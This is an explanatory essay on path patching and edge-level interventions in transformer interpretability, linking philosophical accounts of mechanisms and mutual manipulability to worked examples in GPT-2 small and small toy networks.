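# Path patching and edge-level interventions as tests of how a mechanism is organized

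## Mechanisms, transformer circuits and the basic interventions

Path patching and edge ablation are experimental techniques for studying trained neural networks. A researcher alters the signal that one part of a network sends to another, leaves the first part's other signals unchanged, and measures the change in the output. The techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by working out the computation inside it. In an older and simpler experiment from the same field, the researcher disables or alters a whole part to test whether it matters to the behaviour under study. Biologists run experiments of this kind too, and philosophers of science have written at length about what they establish. Showing that a part matters leaves open what further experiment would show how the parts are arranged.

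### What a mechanism is

"Mechanism" has a technical sense here, which philosophers known as the new mechanists developed from the 1990s on. They drew mostly on cases from biology and were reacting against logical empiricism, which treated an explanation as an argument with laws of nature among its premises. They soon produced many definitions. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) uses a minimal one that the philosopher Stuart Glennan and others adopted. On this definition, a phenomenon's mechanism is a set of parts, also called entities, that act and interact in an organized way, and this organized activity is responsible for the phenomenon.

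The phenomenon is the behavior of the whole system that needs explaining. It also sets the mechanism's boundary, since something belongs to the mechanism only if it is relevant to that phenomenon. A component is a part whose activity contributes to the phenomenon. Organization is how the components are arranged and connected so that they jointly produce it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates organization with a sandpile and a mantle clock. Swapping or rearranging the grains doesn't change the pile's mass, which is the sum of the grains' masses, but doing the same to the clock's parts would change how the clock works.

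The original 2015 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of spatial memory, the capacity by which an animal finds its way around a familiar place. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, generates a map of the surroundings. Interactions among cells underlie the map, and molecular mechanisms underlie those interactions, so a component's activity at one level is itself a phenomenon with its own components at the next level down. A list of the cells would not explain spatial memory without also specifying which cells act on which, and in what order.

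The new mechanists David Kaplan and Carl Craver hold, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the variables in a successful explanatory model in neuroscience correspond to components, activities and organizational features of the real mechanism, and that the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between components. A model can meet this requirement without including every detail, but any arrows in it are claims about causes, and they can be wrong even when the list of parts is right.

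### Mutual manipulability

A brain contains a great deal that has no bearing on spatial memory, and an explanation of spatial memory should leave it out. Philosophers call the relation that separates working parts from everything else constitutive relevance. As Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, define it, an entity or activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it is part of the mechanism responsible for that phenomenon. This names the relation without giving a way to detect it. The best-known way is the one Craver proposed in 2007 under the name of mutual manipulability. Given a candidate that lies inside the system, it asks for two experimental results:

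- Bottom-up: some intervention on the candidate's activity changes the phenomenon.
- Top-down: some intervention on the phenomenon changes the candidate's activity.

In a bottom-up experiment, a researcher might damage a rat's hippocampus and find that the rat no longer remembers its way through a maze. In a top-down experiment, the researcher might have a healthy rat run the maze, record from cells in its hippocampus, and find that their firing changes with the task. Each experiment helps rule out an error that the other can miss. Damage can abolish a behaviour merely because the animal needed the tissue to stay awake or alive. Activity can also rise during a task as a by-product. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that blood flow increases during cognitive tasks, but that this increase doesn't explain the performance.

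Craver claimed that the two results are sufficient for calling something a component, but not that every component would show them. Critics dispute whether it makes sense to "intervene" on a whole to change its own part, and many would keep mutual manipulability only as an account of the evidence that something is a component. That evidential reading is enough for experiments on networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver, Glennan and Povich now hold that a component is something that lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output, which fits well with the evidential reading. A neural network's input and output are easy to identify, and everything between them can be inspected.

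### The parts of a transformer

The networks studied are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a text and computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would continue the text. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

The model starts with a vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total for each token position that passes through the model's layers in order. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP layer), which works on each position separately. Both types of component "read from the stream", meaning that they compute something from the current running total, and add the result back to it.

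An attention head has three inputs, called the query, key and value inputs. At position i, the head multiplies the stream by one learned matrix to get a query vector, qᵢ. At each position j up to and including i, it multiplies the stream by two other matrices to get a key vector, kⱼ, and a value vector, vⱼ. A softmax over j turns the scaled dot products qᵢ · kⱼ into weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one for each i. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, multiplied by a final matrix that converts it back into the stream's format. The query and key inputs together determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what it copies from there. An earlier component can affect a head through any one of these inputs without changing the other two.

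Because components only ever add to the stream, its content at any point is a plain sum:

x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the initial token vector and c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of all the components that have run so far. A later component receives this sum, after a normalization step that rescales it. Every earlier output is therefore present as a term in the input of every later component, however many layers lie between. A head in the last layer can use the output of a head in the first layer directly, with no relay.

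### The graph of possible connections

Researchers draw a transformer as a computational graph. Each node is a component, typically one attention head or one MLP layer, and there are also nodes for the token vectors at the start and the logits at the end. An edge is a direct connection that carries one node's output to one input of a later node. The node that supplies the output is the sender, and the input that the output goes to is the receiver. A path is a chain of edges, and a full path runs from the model's input to its logits. A circuit is a subgraph that someone claims is responsible for one behaviour, so it corresponds to the new mechanists' mechanism for a phenomenon.

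The full graph is dense even for a small model. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have used heavily since, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. A head in the first layer can receive only the token vectors. Each layer adds 13 possible senders for the layers after it, so a head in the twelfth layer has 144 possible senders for each of its three inputs. In total, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits, or 32,491 edges. The number of paths is far larger. At each layer, a path can bypass the heads or enter one of 12 heads through one of three inputs, which gives 37 options. It can then go through the MLP layer or bypass it, which doubles the options to 74. Over 12 layers, this gives 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², complete paths from input to logits.

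An anatomist learns something by tracing a nerve fibre from one brain region to another, because most pairs of regions might not have been connected. A transformer's architecture includes every forward connection, so the existence of a connection is no evidence that it matters for a behaviour. A sender's output may reach a head in a form that the head's matrices barely respond to, or may carry information irrelevant to the task. To explain a given behaviour, researchers therefore claim that a few of these tens of thousands of edges matter and the rest could be removed. Inspecting the matrices gives some guidance, since they are known exactly. But how strongly a head draws on a given sender also depends on where the head attends, which changes with the prompt, so researchers turn to experiments.

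### Ablation and patching

The basic experiment on a node replaces its output with something else while the model runs, lets all later components compute from the altered stream, and compares the logits with those of an untouched run. What to put in the output's place is a choice, and researchers use three main kinds of replacement value. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, as if the component had added nothing. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some set of prompts, which removes what is specific to the present prompt and keeps what is constant. The third kind substitutes the output that the same component gives on another, chosen prompt, and this is activation patching. (The choice can change the result a good deal.)

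Take as the clean input the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". For the contrast input, the researcher changes the second "John" to "Charlie". The grammar is the same and a name should still come next, but neither John nor Mary now appears twice, so the prompt gives no strong reason to prefer either. The measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The researcher runs the model on the contrast input and stores the output of one attention head, then runs it on the clean input and substitutes the stored output at that head. Suppose the logit difference falls from 3 to 1. The token vectors and every earlier component kept their clean values, so this head's own output must have carried something that depends on the repeated name and favours "Mary".

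This is the bottom-up half of mutual manipulability. The head corresponds to the hippocampus, the patch to the lesion, and the logit difference to the rat's performance in the maze. The researcher can also test the top-down half by recording where the head attends on both prompts. If it attends to "Mary" on the clean input and divides its attention on the contrast input, changing the task has changed the component's activity.

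Patching disturbs the model less than lesioning does. On any prompt, the model runs many computations in parallel, such as those that detect that the text is English, that a name should follow, and that some names are more common than others. Two prompts that differ in one word share nearly all of these computations, so patching from one to the other leaves them roughly intact. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. A well-chosen contrast prompt therefore isolates one aspect of the behaviour, and the result holds for that aspect and for prompts of that type. Patching a contrast activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the head's usual signal, while patching a clean activation into the contrast run tests whether that signal is enough to restore the answer.

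In either direction, patching the head's output changes it for every later component that reads it. This is node ablation in the broad sense, whereas edge ablation changes the output for only one receiver. Because the receiver's input is a sum, the researcher can subtract the sender's clean output, add the replacement, and supply the altered sum to that input alone. Path patching does the same along chosen chains of edges. No comparable operation exists for most of biology, where a researcher can seldom change what one cell sends to a second cell without changing what it sends to a third.

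### Interpretability as mechanistic explanation

Several authors have described this research in the new mechanists' terms, most fully Rabiza (2026) in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). On this account, researchers explain a network by decomposing it into parts and operations, localizing the operations in the parts, and recomposing the parts into a model. Rabiza also considers the objection that a neural network is hardly a mechanism because it is a mathematical specification with no physical detail. Rabiza replies that such a specification is a mechanism sketch, which deliberately leaves out the hardware but still limits what any hardware running the network must be able to do.

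Rabiza's main example, a 2021 study by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, addresses how a mechanism is organized. They studied units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They traced the weights leading to these units back to the input, sorted the neurons along the way into families, and drew a schematic of how the families connect. Then they set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the schematic and showed both networks the same synthetic images. The handmade curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones, and Rabiza concludes that the decomposition reflects the circuit's real organization. The handmade network is good evidence that this arrangement can detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 relies on it comes from the traced weights. Tracing is easier in this type of image network, where layers mostly pass their results to the next layer,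 than in a transformer, where attention routes information differently for each prompt. Rabiza does not discuss interventions on single connections.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take the mechanist reading as a premise in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, crediting it to earlier work by Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook. They note that researchers infer the role of internal components by ablating, patching or steering them and watching the model's behaviour. Their own concern is how to divide a network into parts. They doubt that any single division is the true one, and judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, the same applies to connections, since an edge exists only between nodes that somebody has chosen.

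Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as seeking causal-mechanistic explanations, which cover the relevant components, how they are organized and how they interact. They distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer match the model's. Explanatory faithfulness is much harder to achieve and is a better test of organization, because an explanation that reaches the right answer by the wrong steps fails it. But it does not establish which connections the model uses. If two early heads add the same information to the residual stream, an explanation in which a later head uses the first and one in which it uses the second can predict identical activations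 at every layer. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what one of the early heads sends to the later one.

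## Why a test for components leaves their organization open

Mutual manipulability tests whether a single candidate is a component. A researcher who has run both experiments on every candidate ends up with a list of components, and several quite different mechanisms can fit the same list. The new mechanists agree that the arrangement of components matters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists causation, composition and organization as the three central concepts in work on mechanisms. Yet Sheredos (2018), in *Merleau-Ponty’s Implicit Critique of the New Mechanists*, complains that until recently mechanists said little to clarify what organization is.

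### What counts as organization

William Wimsatt approached organization by describing properties of a whole that don't depend on it. These properties are merely aggregative, like the mass of a sandpile, and he set four conditions for them that Craver and others later borrowed. The property must survive rearranging the parts or swapping them. Adding or removing parts may change its amount but not its kind. Joining separate parts or separating linked ones must not change it. And the parts must not help or hinder one another in ways that affect it. Mass meets all four conditions. The working of a clock meets none, and many systems fall in between. In a string of identical lights wired in series, for example, swapping two bulbs makes no difference, but removing one puts out all the others.

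Rearranging the parts is therefore a rough test of whether a behaviour depends on organization at all, though it doesn't reveal what the organization is. Craver distinguishes spatial, temporal and active organization. In a 2000 paper, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver had already described spatial organization as the location, structure and orientation of the parts, and temporal organization as the order, rate and duration of their activities. A neuron's electrical spike depends on both. The neuron's sodium channels have to span the cell membrane, and they have to open before most of the potassium channels because the two currents carry charge in opposite directions and would largely cancel if they started together.

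Active organization is the pattern of interactions among components. On Craver's account, components cooperate or compete with some components and not others, and how they do so matters. Melinda Fagan emphasizes joint action, where two components have properties that "mesh", so that together they do something neither does alone. Sheredos objects that Fagan leaves meshing itself unexplained, but the phenomenon is familiar from locks that need two keys.

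Not every interaction belongs to a mechanism's organization. In Glennan's example, a car engine turns the crankshaft and gives off heat, but only the turning contributes to driving. Sheredos adds that the rear-view mirror might reflect light onto the steering wheel, which is an interaction between two parts of the car but is irrelevant to driving. So a researcher who finds that one part affects another still has to show that the effect contributes to the phenomenon.

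Machamer, Darden and Craver describe a mechanism as running from a start to a finish. William Bechtel has stressed that many biological mechanisms run in cycles instead. In the clock that keeps a cell's daily rhythm, genes produce proteins that build up, shut down those genes and then decay, after which the genes start again, and this feedback loop produces the rhythm. A transformer computing a single next token contains no such loop, because every connection runs forward. But a loop forms when the model adds that token to its input and runs again.

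For experiments on a network, these ideas come down to a checklist:

- Which component acts on which?
- Through which input does the effect arrive (in an attention head, the query, key or value input)?
- In what order do the components act?
- Which effects need several components together, and which need only one out of several?
- Do the components fall into groups or levels, so that several of them act as one larger part?

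### Two systems with the same components

Two small systems each have an input x, two parts A and B, and an output Y. Each of these variables is either 0 or 1.

Chain: A = x, B = A, Y = B

Parallel: A = x, B = x, Y = min(A, B)

In the chain, A copies the input, B copies A, and the output copies B. In the parallel system, A and B each copy the input directly, and the output is 1 only if both are 1. The output always equals the input in both cases, so an observer who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell the systems apart.

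The bottom-up half of the test for components starts at x = 1, where everything is 1. Setting A to 0 makes Y 0 in the chain, because B copies A, and in the parallel system, because min(0, 1) = 0. Setting B to 0 also makes Y 0 in both. In the top-down half, switching x between 0 and 1 switches A and B in both systems. By mutual manipulability, A and B are therefore components of both systems, and every experiment so far has given the same result in the two.

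Either of two further experiments can distinguish the chain from the parallel system. The first keeps x at 1, sets A to 0, and reads B instead of Y. B falls to 0 in the chain but stays at 1 in the parallel system. The second starts from x = 0, sets A to 1, and reads Y. In the chain, B becomes 1 and so does Y. In the parallel system, Y stays at 0 because B is still 0.

Both of these are interventions on a component, and the second even measures the phenomenon, as any bottom-up experiment does. Interventions on components can therefore sometimes reveal organization. Information about organization is lost when the result is reduced to "A is a component", which means only that some change to A changes Y. It leaves out which change was made, what the input was, and what happened to B.

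With two parts, a researcher who can set and read everything can recover the whole arrangement by testing every combination. Four settings of x and B show what A depends on, four settings of x and A show what B depends on, and eight settings of x, A and B show what Y depends on. This is impossible for GPT-2 small, where even two settings for each of the 144 attention heads give 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³. Researchers therefore have to choose experiments that target particular items on the checklist.

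### Matched experiments and causal betweenness

Craver revised the test in 2021, together with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich. In the new version, Craver and colleagues treat a phenomenon as a process that begins with an input condition and ends with an output condition. Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. The touch is the input, the backward movement is the output, and a sensory neuron called ALML is a candidate component. They ask for three experiments:

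- Inhibition: touch the head while silencing the neuron, and see whether this prevents or alters the backward movement.
- Stimulation: drive the neuron artificially, and see whether the worm backs up.
- Activation: touch the head with nothing else disturbed, and see whether the neuron fires as the worm backs up.

The fourth requirement is that the neuron's activity be of the same kind, and within an overlapping range, in all three. Suppose a touch makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, but the experimenter drives it with a steady train at 80 hertz. Calling both "activation" would hide that the experimenter has tested an activity the touch never produces. A patch that gives an attention head an output it never has on real prompts raises the same worry. Craver and colleagues call the full set "matched interlevel experiments" and hold that passing it is sufficient, but not necessary, to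 establish constitutive relevance.

On their view, these experiments work because constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, meaning that the input contributes to the part's activity and that activity contributes to the output. This already implies a little organization, since the part must come after the input and before the output, on a route that connects them. By-products are excluded because they have no effect on the output.

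However, knowing that a part lies between x and Y does not tell us how the parts relate to each other. The chain can be reversed, so that B = x, A = B and Y = A. The original and reversed chains differ only in the order of A and B. In both, A and B lie between x and Y and pass all three experiments with matching values. Adding a parallel system in which either part is enough, with Y = max(A, B), gives four arrangements, which compare as follows.

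| Arrangement | Y after setting A to 0 at x = 1 | Y after setting A to 1 at x = 0 | B after setting A to 0 at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A before B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain, B before A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parallel, both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parallel, either enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns give the results of the inhibition and stimulation experiments, which are the same for the two chains. Measuring B distinguishes them. The parallel systems each fail one experiment. Stimulating A alone has no effect on the output when both parts are needed, and inhibiting A alone has no effect when either part is enough. Craver and colleagues discuss an example of the second type, the two kidneys, each of which can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma without the other. Removing one may have no visible effect, although both are components. Their criterion is only a sufficient condition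 for being a component, so a failed experiment doesn't settle whether A is one. The pattern of failures is still informative about how A and B combine, which Craver and colleagues were not trying to determine.

They suggest picturing a mechanism's stages as a rope of entwined fibres rather than a simple chain, and they allow for branches, joins and built-in redundancy. They also mention other evidence that bears directly on arrangement, such as anatomical evidence that two neurons do not synapse with each other. A transformer's dense wiring provides little evidence of that kind.

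Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the matched experiments may not even establish betweenness, and that the term is ambiguous. It might mean only that the part lies on a causal path, where the input affects the part and the part affects the output. Even then, the input may not affect the output through the part. In an example they take from the statistical literature, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone affects hair growth only when it falls below a threshold. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, it has no effect on hair growth by this path.

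The stricter reading requires that influence can actually pass from the input through the part to the output. Against this reading they construct a counterexample with a part Φ, a second part Ω that always follows the input, and three possible background conditions:

- In the first background, Φ is on whatever the input is, and the output needs both Φ and Ω. Inhibiting Φ abolishes the output.
- In the second, Φ is enough to produce the output but doesn't respond to the input. Stimulating Φ produces the output.
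- In the third, Φ does follow the input, but the output depends on Ω alone. Activating the system normally turns on both Φ and the output.

An experimenter who happens to run the three experiments in these three backgrounds gets three successes with matching values, and classifies Φ as a component. But no influence passes from the input through Φ to the output in any background. The proposed remedy is a standard test from the literature on causation. The experimenter keeps the background fixed, holds Ω at the value it would have had if the input had not changed, changes the input, and watches the output. Here the output never changes, so there is no active route through Φ.

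The counterexample is contrived, but the mistake is easy to make with a language model, where the prompt supplies much of the background. An attention head could respond to a repeated name on some prompts and influence the answer only on others. Pooling the experiments across prompts would make the head look like a link between the name and the answer. The proposed remedy also differs from silencing a neuron, since it blocks one route and leaves the other open.

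### Whether anyone can intervene on a whole

The 2021 revision responded to a logical objection. Craver had originally relied on James Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y changes X and affects Y, if at all, only through X. Without this restriction, a change in Y might come from something else the experimenter did. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that no intervention on a whole can satisfy the restriction with respect to the whole's own parts. For example, a rat's navigation of a maze consists partly of activity in its hippocampus. Anything that changes the navigation must also change some of the underlying activity, and it can't do so through the navigation, because a whole doesn't cause its own parts. Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed because they change several variables at once. Harinen (2018),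 in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness*, agrees that top-down interventions violate the restriction.

Bert Leuridan avoids the obstacle by accepting that constitutive relevance is a special kind of causal relevance. Few have followed him, since most mechanists think that causes must be wholly distinct from their effects. Baumgartner and Casini instead use the obstacle to define constituents. On their No De-Coupling theory, the constituents of a phenomenon are members of a minimal set of its parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also causes a change in at least one member of the set. This has to remain true however many further causes researchers take into account. Unlike matched experiments, the theory gives a criterion for excluding parts as well as including them, but it has no condition about which constituent acts on which.

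Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* defends something closer to the original test by dividing the phenomenon into stages. A component's activity at one moment causes a later stage of the phenomenon, and that stage causes a still later change in the component. The manipulations are then causal relations between events at different times, while constitutive relevance remains non-causal. Sheredos doubts that this removes the problem, because changing the component at one moment also seems to change the stage of the phenomenon under way at that moment. In an online discussion, Krickel acknowledged that the proposal fits a car's engine and its motion, where one change precedes the other, but might not fit the turning of the wheels and the motion.

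Craver and colleagues answer that top-down experimenters intervene on the input, not on the whole. They touch the worm's head and record from a neuron further along. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this gives up the purpose of the original test. They argue that the phenomenon is the dependence of the output on the input, and that changing that dependence would mean rewiring the worm. They also object that constitutive explanation becomes ordinary causal explanation, and that the new criterion cannot show that a part is irrelevant.

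The first of these drawbacks hardly matters for neural networks, because researchers want a causal account of what happens between prompt and logits. The second matters more. Researchers who propose a circuit are claiming that the rest of the model could be removed, so they also need evidence that the rest is irrelevant.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gives a different answer in a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*. Piccinini argues that changing one part can change the behaviour of the whole because the part acts on other parts, which together produce the output. Top-down experiments likewise work from the input through a series of parts. Piccinini concludes that an adequate version of mutual manipulability has to combine constitutive relations with causal relations among the parts. If that is right, every successful bottom-up experiment already depends on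 the mechanism's organization, even when the experimenter learns nothing about that organization. In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler concludes that two proposed empirical criteria for constitutive relevance each supply only part of the information needed for a model that represents both causal links and constitutive relations.

None of this affects an experiment that sets A to 0 and measures B. Neither part contains the other, so changing A does not in itself change B, and a change in B is ordinary evidence that A acts on it. In this respect, whether one part acts on another at the same level is an easier question than the one mutual manipulability was meant to answer.

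The exemption holds only if the parts don't overlap. An attention head overlaps with the layer that contains it, and its output is one of the terms summed in the residual stream. Overwriting the whole stream at some point also overwrites that head's contribution to the sum, which should not be counted as the stream acting on the head. A graph whose nodes are separate heads and MLP layers avoids the problem.

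### Whether organization is in the mechanism or in the explanation

Sheredos draws on an older dispute to question whether mechanisms have an organization to find. In the early twentieth century, the Gestalt psychologists held that some physical systems are wholes in a strong sense. Wolfgang Köhler's example was an electrically charged conductor, in which changing the charge at one point readjusts it everywhere else. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty replied that such wholes exist only for a mind that perceives them. Sheredos argues that the new mechanists are in the Gestalt psychologists' position. They believe in organized wholes whose parts have some of their properties only within the whole, but they explain systems by taking them apart, and they haven't agreed on what relation binds the parts together. The organized whole therefore looks like an assumption they bring to the research.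 He thinks that until someone gives a satisfactory account of that relation, it is more modest to regard organization as a feature of our explanations.

Bechtel's later work gives the argument some support. He holds that biological mechanisms have no sharp boundaries in space or time, and that scientists draw boundaries as a useful simplification.

The argument is weakest in how it describes the method. When an experimenter silences a neuron in a moving worm or patches a head in a running model, the rest of the system keeps working and responds to the change, so the part isn't studied in isolation. If the experimenter sets A to 0, whether B is then 0 or 1 doesn't depend on what anyone assumed beforehand, so this kind of dependence is as objective as any other experimental finding. The argument is stronger against the claim that A and B form one unit with a definite boundary, because no measurement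 of B could establish that. The proposal that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, which appeared three years later, is an attempt at the sort of account that Sheredos found missing, but it is still disputed.

Laura Franklin-Hall made a related complaint in 2016. On her reading, the new mechanists require an explanation to represent causal relations, divide the system into the proper parts, and describe it at the right level. She argues that they haven't spelled out these requirements well enough to separate good explanations from bad ones. A clock illustrates the difficulty with parts. If we imagine it divided into one-millimetre cubes, removing many of them would stop the clock, and running the clock changes the motion of the metal inside them. These cubes would therefore qualify as components under mutual manipulability, but nobody would accept a list of them as an explanation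 of how the clock works.

Glennan had already suggested two constraints. The behaviour under study determines which parts and interactions are relevant, and a part should have enough independent reality that someone could remove it and examine its properties elsewhere. A gear satisfies the second constraint better than a cube containing slivers of three gears. But the constraints don't obviously settle whether to divide the mechanism into gears or larger assemblies of gears. Another reply is to accept several divisions and judge each by its usefulness, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues do for neural networks.

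On that second reply, experiments can still show which part acts on which, but only after someone has chosen the parts. In the two-part example, if we treat A and B as a single part C, the chain and the parallel system both become x → C → Y. Setting all of C to 0 makes Y 0 in either system, and setting all of it to 1 makes Y 1, so these interventions can't distinguish the two systems, although neither system has changed. Similarly, a researcher who treats each layer of GPT-2 small as one part can't find out which of a layer's 12 heads a later component relies on.

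## How path patching isolates a connection

In the two-part systems, setting A to 0 and reading B distinguished the chain from the parallel arrangement. With more parts, the same experiment gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a researcher replaces the output of a head in the third layer of GPT-2 small, and the output of a head in the ninth layer changes. The later head may use the earlier head's output directly, or it may use the output of a head in between that the replacement also changed. Path patching separates these possibilities by changing only what the later head (the receiver) gets directly from the earlier head (the sender).

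### Four forward passes

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their clean inputs were such sentences, and each contrast input was the same sentence with three unrelated names. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or else the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure takes four forward passes, or complete runs of the model from prompt to logits:

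1. Run the model on the contrast input and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean input and store the activations.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but give the sender its stored contrast output and hold every other head at its stored clean output. Let the MLP layers and normalization steps recompute. Record the value the receiver would take under these conditions, such as the later head's query vector.
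4. Run it on the clean input once more, with the sender back at its clean output. At the receiver, substitute the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

The change in logit difference from an ordinary clean run to the fourth pass measures how much the connection matters. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass stops them from relaying the sender's change to the receiver. The logits of that pass usually can't measure the connection, because the sender's contrast output also reaches the later MLP layers and the logits themselves. The fourth pass confines the change to the receiver. It has to let later heads recompute, since the receiver may affect the logits only through them. (When the receiver is the final state of the stream, nothing is left to recompute, and the fourth pass gives the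 same logits as the third.)

Comparing the receiver's value recorded in the third pass with its clean value shows whether the sender affects the receiver on this prompt. The fourth pass shows whether that effect contributes to the behaviour.

In this procedure, a connection is "direct" if no other attention head lies between the sender and receiver. MLP layers may lie between them, because the third pass lets those layers recompute. If the sender is in layer 4 and the receiver in layer 8, the signal can go through or bypass each of the MLP layers 4 to 7, which makes 2⁴, or 16, routes. Path patching changes all 16 together and treats them as one connection. Because only heads move information between token positions, and routes through other heads are excluded, the altered signal stays at the position where the sender wrote it until the receiver reads it.

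A researcher can name several receivers at once, such as the query inputs of three heads that seem to do the same job. The fourth pass then sets each query to its recorded value. If one of these heads comes after another, its query won't reflect the change in the earlier head's output, so the procedure ignores that interaction. Wang and colleagues switched to ordinary activation patching when they needed to keep such interactions.

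### A separate copy of the input for every path

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths in any computational graph. They explain it with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, and a residual stream:

G(x) = f1(A) + A, where A = f0(x) + x

For example, let f0(x) = 2x and f1(a) = 3a, with a clean input of 1 and a contrast input of 0. On the clean input, f0 gives 2, A is 3, f1 gives 9, and the output is 12. On the contrast input, all four values are 0.

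Both f1 and the output read A, so nobody can change A for f1 alone while they share it. The remedy is to copy A, along with everything that feeds into it, so that each reader has its own copy. The same step then applies to any other part of the graph with more than one reader, and repeating it eventually gives each path a separate copy of the input. For this network, the result is

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

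If all four copies have the same value, G_T equals G. On the clean input, the path from x₀ bypasses both layers and contributes 1, the path from x₁ goes through only f0 and contributes 2, the path from x₂ goes through only f1 and contributes 3, and the path from x₃ goes through both and contributes 6. These add up to 12.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of the paths that matter. The researcher feeds the clean input to the listed paths and the contrast input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change. Suppose someone claims that f1 does not use what f0 writes. Then the path from x₃ should not matter, so x₃ gets the contrast input, and G_T(1, 1, 1, 0) is 6. The output has fallen by half, so the claim is false. Wang and colleagues perform the same operation, but they give the contrast signal to the connection they suspect matters and expect a large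 change.

The same network shows what changes when a replacement reaches only some of the components that read an output. In each row below, x stays at 1 and at least one reader receives f0's contrast output, 0, instead of its clean output, 2.

| Readers that get f0's contrast output | A as f1 reads it | A as the output reads it | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| f1 and the output | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
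| f1 only | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| The output only | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The second row is an ordinary node ablation. It establishes that f0 matters, and the cost of 8 would have been the same if f0 had sent everything straight to the output or everything through f1. The last two rows show that three quarters of f0's contribution goes through f1. (The two costs add up to 8 because f0 and f1 are linear. In a real network they often don't add up.)

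### Which routes each intervention changes

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, rank interventions by how finely they divide a variable's influence. A node intervention gives a variable the same value for every variable that depends directly on it. An edge intervention can give it a different value for each outgoing edge, and a path intervention can give it a different value for each chain of edges that starts from it. Each type includes the one before it as a special case.

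In the two-layer network, edge interventions can isolate every path, because each path has an edge that no other path uses. This is no longer true with a third layer. Let f2(b) = 2b take the old output of 12 as input and add its result, so that the new output is 12 + 24 = 36. The path through all three layers contributes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Replacing the edge from f0 to f1 lowers the output by 18, because that edge is also part of a path that skips f2. Replacing the edge from f1 to f2 also lowers it by 18, because that edge is also part of a path that skips f0. Replacing the edge at either end of the path lowers it by 24. To isolate the path's contribution of 12, f2 has to receive 3 from f1 while the final output still receives 9 from f1. f1 produces 3 when f0's contribution is missing and x is still 1. This is neither f1's clean output nor its contrast output, so stored activations from the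 two ordinary runs don't contain it.

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) computes such values by following one path at a time. The method starts at the input and calculates how the message to the next node on the path would change. It adds that change to the node's otherwise clean input, calculates the resulting change in the node's output, and passes on only that difference. For the path through all three layers, the change is −2 after f0, −6 after f1 and −12 after f2, and the output falls by 12. When the replacement comes from a contrast prompt, the arithmetic is the same as giving the contrast input to a single copy in the path-copied network.

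Brunello and colleagues argue that edge-based methods attribute to a path the effects of other paths that share its edges. Despite its name, the path patching of Wang and colleagues is an edge intervention in this sense, because the sender's contrast output reflects everything upstream of the sender, and everything downstream of the receiver is recomputed. If the sender is in layer 4 of GPT-2 small and the receiver is the query input of a head in layer 8, the intervention affects about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ complete paths from input to logits.

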